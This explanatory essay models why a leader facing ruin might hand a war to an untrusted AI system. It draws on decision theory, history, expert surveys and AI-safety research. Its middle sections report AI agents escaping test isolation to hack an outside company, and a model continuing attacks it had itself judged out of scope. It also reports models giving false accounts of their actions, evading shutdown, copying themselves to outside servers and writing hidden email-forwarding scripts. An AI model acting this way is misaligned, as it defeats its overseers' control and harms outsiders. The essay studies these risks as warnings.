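# When a Leader Facing Ruin Risks Everyone's Future on an Untrusted AI

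## The leader, the AI system and everyone else

To a leader who is about to lose a war, or to lose power, a dangerous option with some chance of escape can look better than waiting for ruin. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) adds a new option of this kind. A desperate government could give an AI system wide authority over its army, communications and weapons before anyone knew whether the system would obey. If it did not, the harm could spread far beyond the war, in the worst case to everyone alive and everyone who would have come after them. Economists, moral philosophers, international lawyers and researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly without reference to one another.

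In a hypothetical case, the president of a country of nine million people is losing a war to a larger neighbour. His generals expect the capital to fall in about five weeks, and he expects to be imprisoned or shot after that. A state laboratory has built an AI system that can plan operations, steer drones and break into enemy networks faster than any staff of officers, and the laboratory's director thinks it could turn the war around. To do so, it would have to issue orders across the armed forces without waiting for human approval, because waiting would take away the speed that makes it useful. The president asks whether the system will do what he tells it and give the authority back when the war is over. The director cannot show that it will. In trials it mostly followed instructions, but it occasionally worked around them, and twice its account of what it had done was false. She has not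 had time to find out why.

This president expects ruin if he turns the offer down, whether through defeat, overthrow, prison or death. He is tempted by what economists call gambling for resurrection, which means choosing a risky option with a poor average result because only a lucky outcome can avert ruin. The textbook example is an insolvent bank. Suppose the bank owes its uninsured depositors 100 million dollars and holds assets worth 90 million. If it closes today, the depositors get 90 million and the owners get nothing. The owners can instead put everything into a venture with one chance in five of returning 130 million and four chances in five of returning 50 million. The average return is 66 million, well below the 90 million invested. The gamble still benefits the owners, who keep 30 million if it succeeds and get nothing if it fails, as they would if the bank closed. But the depositors'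 expected payout drops from 90 million to 60 million.

The president is in roughly the same position as the owners, though how much danger he would accept depends on how much worse than defeat the worst outcome looks to him. That outcome is much worse than a bad loan, and describing it takes three terms.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend and would reject. For example, a system trained to win simulated battles might learn to treat a ceasefire order as an obstacle to winning. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. For example, the president orders the system off, but the drones keep flying and copies of the program keep running on computers abroad. In this gamble, a catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity by an AI system. If humanity is disempowered, people may go on living,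 but they no longer decide anything important about their future and cannot win that power back.

Each of these can happen without the next. A misaligned system may be easy to switch off, and a system that escapes may do only limited damage. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates the steps for this reason. He first asks whether some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars, then whether such power-seeking would grow until it disempowered nearly all of humanity. He makes it a further premise that this would be a catastrophe, because someone could accept the first two claims and still dispute how bad the result would be.

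Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify the ways a dangerously misaligned system might come into use. These include developers failing to recognise the misalignment and people deploying such a system voluntarily. The president fits neither description well. He does not want a misaligned system, but he knows he cannot tell whether this one is misaligned, and he may use it anyway.

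### Why authority is hard to take back

The president may tell himself that he will take back control once the front holds, but this is hard even if the system does not resist. The officers who used to do the work have moved to other posts or lost touch with the situation, and the enemy can attack during the hours they need to pick it up again, so switching the system off can mean losing a battle. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, cite a warning that armies can come to depend so heavily on automation that no human has meaningful control. They expect loss of control to come gradually more often than all at once. A misaligned system may also resist, because staying switched on and keeping its resources would help it reach almost any goal. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear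 accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people containing it, perhaps more skilfully than they work against it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list early signs from research and from systems in use, including models that got round shutdown mechanisms and models that copied themselves to outside servers. They still called full loss of control hypothetical in February 2026.

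### Why its own users may not trust it

Developers train a large AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it to find out what it does. The tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes how staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring.

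A much more serious failure had already happened that month. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got round the isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced most of this to one unreleased research model and acknowledged that the models were running with reduced safeguards. No one had told the agents (AI programs that carry out many steps on their own) to attack an outside company. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says OpenAI asked the agents to do well in an exam, so they went to another company to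 steal information that would help.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page account by the company and a 91-page analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

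In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and it explained what it had done less reliably. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, and spoke of a trade-off, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The trade-off matters for the president because he wants a system that pushes through obstacles, and OpenAI was finding it difficult to combine that persistence with respect for limits.

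The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found related behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated exercises, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs GPT-6 Astra kept attacking after being explicitly told that everything not listed as in scope was off limits, and its reasoning sometimes identified a step as out of bounds before it went ahead. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also gives the institute's caveats that OpenAI's normal safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

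On 20 September, an agent in training, running on a different model, got through a gap in network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That is a quick response for a company, but a long time to leave a system running if it has the authority to launch drones. In October, Forlini (2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

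On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. According to KPBS, OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem. That reply has some support, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in tests that had a live internet connection by mistake. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

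The newest case is smaller. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after a reset of the text it was working from, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads).

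Russell calls such events "significant loss of control", and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. This use of the phrase is looser than the definition above. None of these incidents is reported to have left a developer unable to shut down its system. Many took place in tests, some with weakened safeguards, and in the Hugging Face case the agents seem to have been overdoing a task people had set them. The incidents are good evidence that the leading developers, even with money and outside help, cannot yet promise that their systems will not exceed their orders, but poor evidence that today's systems would try to seize power.

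Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups deep access to its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that one of them, Apollo Research, has the task of finding out whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. A government five weeks from defeat has no time for an inquiry like that. It would also be inclined to remove safeguards, since each one slows the system down.

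No government is on record as taking this gamble with an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments about it rest on models of how people choose under risk, on analogies with banks, earlier wars and other dangerous technologies, and on law that states wrote to deal with other dangers. They can show what a desperate leader has reason to do, but not how often such leaders would do it.

### Who bears the risk

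A factory that empties its waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, while the villages downstream get foul water and dead fish. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. If the factory instead keeps its waste behind a cheap dam that might burst, the villages live with the danger even in years when the dam holds. This is a risk externality, the part of a risk that falls on people other than the one who chooses to take it. Critch and Krueger quote a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny that describes extinction risks as market failures, because no individual notices a private benefit from paying to reduce them. The president is an extreme case. If the system escapes, he loses his office and perhaps his life, which he expected to lose anyway, so nearly all of the additional loss falls on other people.

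The people under his rule have no say. They may well share in the gain, since victory would spare them an occupation, but most could expect to live through a defeat that the president would not survive. Some would back the gamble if he asked, but he is unlikely to ask, and a handful of officials would decide in secret within days.

A bystander is a person or state that takes no part in the conflict and gains nothing from either side's victory, such as a farmer on another continent. Her life goes on as before if the AI system turns the war around, but she dies or loses her freedom along with everyone else if it causes a catastrophe. People in the enemy country are not bystanders in this sense. They are worse off in one respect, since they lose even if the system works perfectly, but their government is a party to the war and can offer the president terms.

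Future generations don't exist yet, so they cannot vote, protest or bargain. After an extinction they would never be born, and there would be nobody to complain. Even people with far more time to think than the president has tend to leave them out of their calculations. Matheny observed in the same paper that risk assessments rarely place any value on the existence of future generations.

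## Why ruin makes the risk look small to the leader

The president is choosing between two bets. If he rejects the AI system, he will either win the war or meet the ruin he expects. If he uses it, he may win, meet the same ruin, or set off a catastrophe. How much danger he accepts depends on how likely each outcome is and how much better or worse it seems to him than the others. The following model, developed for this report, puts this into one formula. It is deliberately simple and assumes that a single leader decides and weighs each outcome by its probability.

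The leader's outcomes can be scored on a scale where victory is 1 and his own death, with the rest of the world going on as before, is 0. Ruin has the value r, which is close to 0 if he expects a firing squad and higher if he expects a quiet exile. Catastrophe has the value −k, where k measures how much worse than his own death it looks to him. For a leader who cares about nobody else, k is roughly 0, and it grows the more he cares about other people.

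The chance of victory is s without the AI system and p with it, and c is the chance that using it causes a catastrophe. Without the system he meets ruin whenever he fails to win, so refusing is worth

s + (1 − s)r.

With the system he meets ruin only if there is neither a victory nor a catastrophe, so the gamble is worth

p + (1 − p − c)r − ck.

The gamble pays if it is worth more than refusing. Subtracting r from both amounts and collecting terms leaves

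(p − s)(1 − r) > c(r + k).

On the left is the extra chance of victory, multiplied by what the leader gains from winning instead of losing. On the right is the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the distance between losing and catastrophe. Dividing by (r + k) gives the tolerated risk, c*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the gamble still looks worthwhile to him:

c* = (p − s)(1 − r)/(r + k).

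The fraction (1 − r)/(r + k) is the prize ratio, π. It is how much better winning is than losing, divided by how much better losing is than catastrophe, in the leader's view. The formula shortens to c* = π(p − s), where p − s is how much the system raises the chance of victory and π is the risk of catastrophe the leader will accept for each unit of that increase.

### A doomed leader and a secure one

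Suppose defeat means death, so r = 0, and the president considers catastrophe as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, so k = 1. The prize ratio is then 1 and the tolerated risk is p − s. He has a 5 per cent chance of winning on his own and a 40 per cent chance with the AI system, so he tolerates up to a 35 per cent risk of catastrophe. If his advisers put the risk at 30 per cent, using the system gives him a 40 per cent chance of victory, a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of the defeat he was expecting anyway. By his own values that is worth 0.10, twice the 0.05 he gets by refusing.

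Now suppose a leader has exactly the same values as the president but is winning her war. Her chance of victory is 90 per cent without the system and 95 per cent with it, and she tolerates a risk of 5 per cent. She is more careful than the president because even a perfect system could add only ten points to her chance of winning.

If estimates of the danger run from 2 to 20 per cent, the secure leader has to find out which is right, but the president does not, because he would go ahead at any of those figures. He does need an accurate estimate of p, the system's chance of winning the war, because each percentage point by which the laboratory overstates it adds a point to the risk he tolerates. If the true chance were 15 per cent, he should accept a risk of no more than 10 per cent.

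Victory, ruin and catastrophe exclude one another, so p + c cannot exceed 1. This limits the risk of catastrophe to 60 per cent for the president and 5 per cent for the secure leader. At k = 1, the secure leader's limit is also the most risk she would tolerate. At that level, the system would replace her 10 per cent chance of defeat with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and she would be indifferent between the two.

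The president would tolerate a risk of catastrophe of up to 0.35 divided by k. At k = 0.5 the formula gives 70 per cent, but the risk can be at most 60 per cent. When k is below about 0.58, no possible risk of catastrophe would stop him. As k approaches 0, the formula's result grows without limit, because a catastrophe would take from him only what he was about to lose anyway. If k were negative, because he would rather see everyone ruined along with him than lose alone, the danger would make the gamble more attractive to him.

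Some models of AI rivalry make a similar assumption. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that a state sees decisive defeat by a rival as just as bad as nuclear war or disempowerment by a misaligned AI. In the terms used here, r + k is then 0, so any system that improves the odds of victory is worth using, however dangerous it is. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. That correction is plainly right for a country's population, but the original assumption is close to right for a leader who will be shot when the capital falls.

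*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes military leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they make them more autonomous, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. It argues that rational actors may accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction on those terms. With s = 0.01, c = 0.10 and r = 0 in the formula, the gamble is worth taking at k = 1 if the weapons raise the chance of victory above 11 per cent, and at k = 5 if they raise it above 51 per cent. Even if the weapons won the war every time they didn't cause a catastrophe, the risk would be worth taking only up to a k of 8.9. The paper's claim therefore holds over a wide range of values, but it fails for a leader who minds a catastrophe ten times as much as losing. The 10 per cent is also the chance of losing control, which may not lead to catastrophe, so c could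 be a good deal lower.

A leader can usually choose how much authority to give an AI system. The president could let it plan operations while officers approve each strike, or he could drop the approvals. Each extra piece of authority raises both his chance of winning, p, and the risk of catastrophe, c. He will keep adding authority as long as each additional percentage point of risk raises his chance of winning by at least 1/π points, where π is his prize ratio. With π = 1, he drops the approvals if that adds six points to his chance of winning and four to the risk of catastrophe. A leader who would lose only her office, with r = 0.6 and k = 1, has a prize ratio of 0.25 and would want at least sixteen points added to her chance of winning for the same increase in risk.

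*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, but grants that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational.

### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists explained why losing leaders gamble decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied heads of state who know far more about a foreign intervention than the people who can remove them. Because those people cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision when it began, they have to judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also means that leaders who made the best possible decision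 in a hard case will sometimes be removed because they were unlucky. Downs and Rocke call another effect of the threat paradoxical. Once a war is going badly, ending it means losing office, so the leader continues a war that well-informed citizens would stop.

In that account the trouble starts with what the public does not know. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, removed this ingredient and got a gamble all the same. In their model everyone knows how the war stands. Leaders care only about office, and a leader keeps it if more than half of a group of supporters backs him. The outcome of the war, x, runs from 0 for total defeat to 1 for complete victory, and each supporter is more likely to back the leader the better it goes. In the simplest case, with n supporters, his chance of staying in office is approximately

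Φ[√n(x − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Drawn as a graph, this is an S-shaped curve, almost flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. A leader on the lower bend gains more from an improvement than he loses from a setback of the same size, so he seeks risk. A leader on the upper bend avoids it. Goemans and Fey do not need to assume that anyone is reckless by temperament, because the rule for keeping office produces both attitudes.

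In the model, the leader can then choose any gamble whose average result equals the outcome the war is heading for. If a string were pulled tight over the top of the curve, the best gamble would be between the two outcomes where the straight part of the string touches the curve. With 200 supporters, for example, a leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 has about an 8 per cent chance of keeping office. His best gamble ends at 0.61 about 65 per cent of the time and in total defeat otherwise, which raises his chance of keeping office to about 62 per cent. The average outcome is still 0.4, so his country does no better overall, and it now runs a 35 per cent risk of losing everything.

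Goemans and Fey also prove when two such leaders will settle instead. One makes an offer, and the other can accept it or gamble. If the losing leader makes the offer, the other side has no reason to accept less than the war is already giving it, so he gambles. If the losing leader receives the offer, and the groups of supporters are large enough, the result depends on whose supporters care more about the war. The two sides settle if the winner's supporters care more, because a modest concession is then enough to save the loser. If the loser's supporters care more, saving him would take such a large concession that the winning leader prefers to let him gamble.

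Their historical case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to sink merchant ships without restriction. By the end of 1916 its leaders no longer expected to win the war as it was going, and they believed that a peace without gains would end the monarchy and their own privileges. Unrestricted submarine warfare might force Britain to negotiate. It would probably also bring the United States into the war, and the day before the decision the senior commanders agreed to count on that. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked where he expected to be by autumn without the submarines. That reply covers only s and r, the chances and the cost of refusing, and leaves out what failure would add. Less than three months after the decision, President Wilson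 asked Congress to declare war.

Goemans and Fey treat the submarines as one of a series of gambles, from attempts to stir up revolution in Russia in 1915 to the last offensives of 1918. A leader who gambles and fails without being overthrown is usually even more desperate, and will look for a bigger gamble. They picked the case deliberately, though, and say it cannot replace a test on a large number of wars.

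Goemans and Fey's proof also depends on the assumption that leaders care only about office, which makes total defeat no worse for them than a moderate defeat that removes them from office. In the formula, r and k are both 0. They say that letting leaders care about the outcome too would not change their results much, which seems reasonable for a war whose worst outcome is defeat. But when catastrophe is possible, the main question is how much the leader cares about the outcome, and neither theory provides an answer.

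Limited liability works in a similar way. The owners of an insolvent bank can lose only what they invested. Tan (2025) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that standard models of risky investment also limit the investor's loss to the money already put into the project. He argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all the intellectual work that people do) removes this limit, because failure could ruin everyone. The president still has little more to lose, but because of his circumstances rather than the law, since he already expects to lose almost everything. The comparison is too kind to him because the bank's depositors chose to lend it their money and could have asked for higher interest or taken their savings elsewhere, while people on other continents have no such choice about the president's risk. It is also too harsh, because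 the bank's owners survive its collapse and the president would be caught in the catastrophe himself.

### Whether his own danger restrains him

In May 2025, Matthew Barnett based a serious objection on that last difference, in a comment on the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which had argued that competition was pushing everyone towards a dangerous technology. A factory's waste can harm only the people downstream, but extinction would also kill the engineers and investors who caused it and wipe out the billions of dollars they hold in shares. The benefits of advanced AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach most people, whoever built it. Barnett concluded that each company, in weighing its own interests, already takes into account much of what society would want it to. If companies appear to be racing, he thinks it is mainly because they disagree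 about the facts, with some expecting more growth or less danger than others do.

Barnett was writing about AI companies, and the formula supports much of what he says about them. The founder of a laboratory that comes second is still rich and free, so r might be 0.9. Suppose a reckless release would raise her chance of coming first by 50 points and she cares about nobody else, so that k = 0. Her tolerated risk is 0.5 × 0.1/0.9, or about 5.6 per cent. She refuses larger risks only because she has a good life to lose. That is real restraint, but a 5.6 per cent risk to everybody is a lot to accept for first place, and the limit takes account of only her own life among billions.

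A decision-maker who counts the whole loss can be far stricter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster economic growth from advanced AI against a risk of extinction that mounts as output grows. The result depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. When θ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, no matter how much AI speeds up growth. When θ is 1 or less, the planner tolerates much more, and more still as growth accelerates. So even a very large loss does not guarantee caution if the prize can grow large enough to match it. The prize ratio is small for people who already live well and would gain little from more wealth.

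The president's prize is his life. In the formula, r is what a leader would still have after a defeat but would lose in a catastrophe, so his concern for himself enters through r. If r is 0, the danger to himself drops out and only k limits the risk he will tolerate. The table gives the tolerated risk for three leaders: the president, the secure leader described above, and a secure leader with the same chances who would lose office but keep her life and freedom.

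| k | Doomed, expects death (s = 0.05, p = 0.40, r = 0) | Secure, expects death if defeated (s = 0.90, p = 0.95, r = 0) | Secure, expects retirement if defeated (s = 0.90, p = 0.95, r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any possible risk (up to 60%) | any possible risk (up to 5%) | 3.3% |
| 1 | 35% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.19% |
| 100 | 0.35% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

When k is 0, only the leader who can expect a retirement accepts less than the maximum possible risk, and she does so purely out of self-interest. Barnett's argument describes her well but fails for the president, whose stake in the world's survival ends in about five weeks if he refuses. This is also why giving a leader a safe way out could matter. When k is 100, all three leaders are cautious, but the president still tolerates more than seventeen times as much risk as the leader who would retire.

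The president's personal stake may be even smaller than the table assumes. If the catastrophe were disempowerment rather than extinction, he might prefer it to the firing squad. The catastrophe may also come late. A system that won the war, kept its authority and seized power twenty years later would give him twenty years he would not otherwise have, and if he is already old, he might die before the takeover.

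### How much the leader cares

Theory cannot supply k. A leader may care a great deal about his country's children and the human future and still take such a risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, explains why. A person may strongly dislike the idea of human extinction and still contribute to it, because she weighs only a chance of it against a benefit she is sure to feel. In one of Grace's examples, a developer can release the largest AI model yet or cancel the project. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. She values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times more than her career, and cancelling would badly damage her career.

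If cancelling would certainly end the leader's career and releasing the model would save it unless catastrophe followed, the formula has s = 0, p = 0.99 and r = 0. If she valued humanity's future ten times as much as her career (k = 10), she would tolerate a risk of 9.9 per cent. A 1 per cent risk would stop her only if she valued humanity's future about 99 times as much as her career. AI Impacts adds that people commonly give future strangers much less weight than their present selves, and that many say they do not care about humanity's survival for its own sake. The harm from going ahead looks smaller still to someone who believes that others will take the same risk anyway.

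On the other hand, k could be enormous if a leader's concern for strangers added up. Suppose the president gives each of the world's eight billion people one-millionth of the weight he gives himself. Summed over everyone, that makes k about 8,000, and the risk he tolerates falls to about 1 in 23,000. Barnett's conclusion would then hold for the president too, but because he cares about others rather than because he is in danger himself. Few people's concern for strangers seems to add up this way. Grace points out that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it, and a leader who has already sent thousands of his own citizens to die in a losing war has given some evidence of how little weight he puts on other people's lives. Still, no one has measured k for any head of government, and raising it from 1 to 8,000 turns a president who accepts a one-in-three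 risk into one who refuses almost any.

He also needs other people to carry out the decision, and their values of r may be higher than his. The laboratory's director could probably find work abroad after a defeat. If that makes ruin worth 0.7 to her, then with the president's odds and k = 1 she tolerates a risk of about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent she would refuse to switch the system on, while he would do it without hesitation. He can change her decision by threatening to have her shot if the capital falls, because that lowers her r.

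## How large the loss is for the living and the unborn

With k = 1, the president would go ahead at any risk of catastrophe up to 35 per cent. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 35 per cent risk to 8 billion people would mean 2.8 billion expected deaths. In any one world the system either kills everyone or it doesn't, but if presidents took the same gamble in many separate worlds, the average toll would be 2.8 billion per world. Disempowerment might leave most people alive, so where that is the more likely outcome, the figure overstates the deaths. It also leaves out what the survivors would lose.

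Even a tiny risk of killing everyone also means many expected deaths. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a company that releases an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

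The president has more at stake than a product, so the calculation should include the lives that victory would save. Suppose defeat would kill one in twenty of his nine million citizens, or 450,000 people, and victory would kill nobody. This ignores deaths in the enemy country, which could push the result either way. The system raises his chance of winning by 35 points, so if there is no catastrophe it saves 157,500 lives on average. A 1 in 51,000 risk of extinction would cancel that benefit. If he counted only his own citizens, he could accept a risk of up to 1.8 per cent, because most of them would survive a defeat but none would survive extinction. His own limit is about 19 times higher than that.

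He might answer that occupation would be as bad as death for each of his citizens. The system would then save the equivalent of 3.15 million lives, and the break-even risk would rise to about 1 in 2,500. Even then, to defend a 35 per cent risk he would have to value one compatriot as much as nearly 890 foreigners. A president who gave each stranger a millionth of the weight he gives himself would refuse any risk above 1 in 23,000, but he would still accept up to 350,000 expected deaths.

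### Whether the loss has a limit

The loss to people alive now is finite, like the leader's. They can lose at most about 8 billion lives, which is already enough for the comparison above. A future of suffering under an AI system could be worse than death for those who lived through it, but it would still fall on a limited number of living people.

The loss would be vast even if it included only people alive today. It has no clear limit if it also includes people who would otherwise have been born, because nobody knows how many there would have been. Whether to include them is a question in moral philosophy, separate from the factual disputes among researchers about how probable the loss is.

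### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, which also published the essay on developers' incentives and has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

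The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. People often shorten the question's wording. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, describes the median as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all", but that figure also includes futures in which people survive without power.

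The mean is almost twice the median because a minority gave very high answers, such as 80 or 90 per cent. The mean is more relevant to expected deaths because, if each respondent is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their answers. If every catastrophe is an extinction, a risk of 18.3 per cent means almost 1.5 billion expected deaths, and a risk of 1 per cent means 80 million.

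One respondent in four answered 1 per cent or lower. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes the spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything, and asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. Other surveys do little to narrow the range. Participants in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament gave AI roughly a 3 per cent chance of wiping out humanity before 2100, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, described in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the danger before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

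Individual estimates also rest on different assumptions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without naming a period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a 2026 paper that collects such figures, also includes a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Surveys of "catastrophe" may include losses much smaller than extinction. The 272 experts in IDM's article judged many kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic by 2030, where catastrophic meant more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars.

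Researchers' answers may also not express settled beliefs. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that they overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. However, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 round for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The latest sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

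None of these figures measures c, the chance that one government's use of one AI system causes a catastrophe, because respondents were judging all future AI, including the possibility that nobody ever builds a system capable of taking over. c is close to 0 if the president's system is too weak to overpower anyone, but it could be far above the average answer if the system is strong enough, has authority over an army and has already disobeyed in trials.

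The surveys still matter to him because they would let him cite respectable support for almost any figure. About three-quarters of the respondents put the risk from AI as a whole at 25 per cent or less. If his advisers used any of those answers as an estimate of c, he would be within his limit of 35 per cent and could switch the system on.

### What the living would pay to avoid it

Economists value small reductions in the risk of death by looking at what people pay for them. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they spend $10 million to save one life on average. That amount is the value of a statistical life.

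The Stanford economist Chad Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, applies the dollar value of a life to AI risk. At 10 million dollars a life, a person should be willing to pay 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's US national income per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

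Willingness to pay is only half the calculation, since money spent on safety may not buy much of it. Jones therefore models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. It should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in reduced risk as it would have been in consumption. That condition gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk and δ is the risk. The value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, is v. The last term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.

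Jones then sets η at 0.01, δ at 1 per cent and v at 180, which he considers the smallest plausible values. Their product is 1.8 per cent, and solving for s gives just under 1.8 per cent of income, or about 530 billion dollars for an economy the size of America's. The calculation counts only what living people would lose by dying, with each person valuing only their own life.

The weak point is η, which Jones marks with a question mark, since nobody has measured how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI. In a fuller version of the model, he draws the uncertain quantities at random ten million times, with the initial risk ranging from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of national income, but in a third of the runs it is zero, because the danger is too small or spending reduces it too little. If people also give modest weight to a future generation of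 the same size, the average rises to 18.4 per cent.

Jones's earlier work, summarised in the slides, supports a risk close to the president's only under some assumptions. He imagines that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. If extra consumption loses its value slowly, as in the common assumption of logarithmic utility, people should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, which is nearly the president's figure. If it loses value faster, the limit falls to 2 per cent or less, unless AI also halves death rates, in which case the limit is about 25 per cent.

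In Jones's example, though, the people who bear the risk also receive the growth and the cures. As he puts it, each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters to them. A farmer on another continent gets no cure for cancer if the president wins his war, so any added risk makes her worse off.

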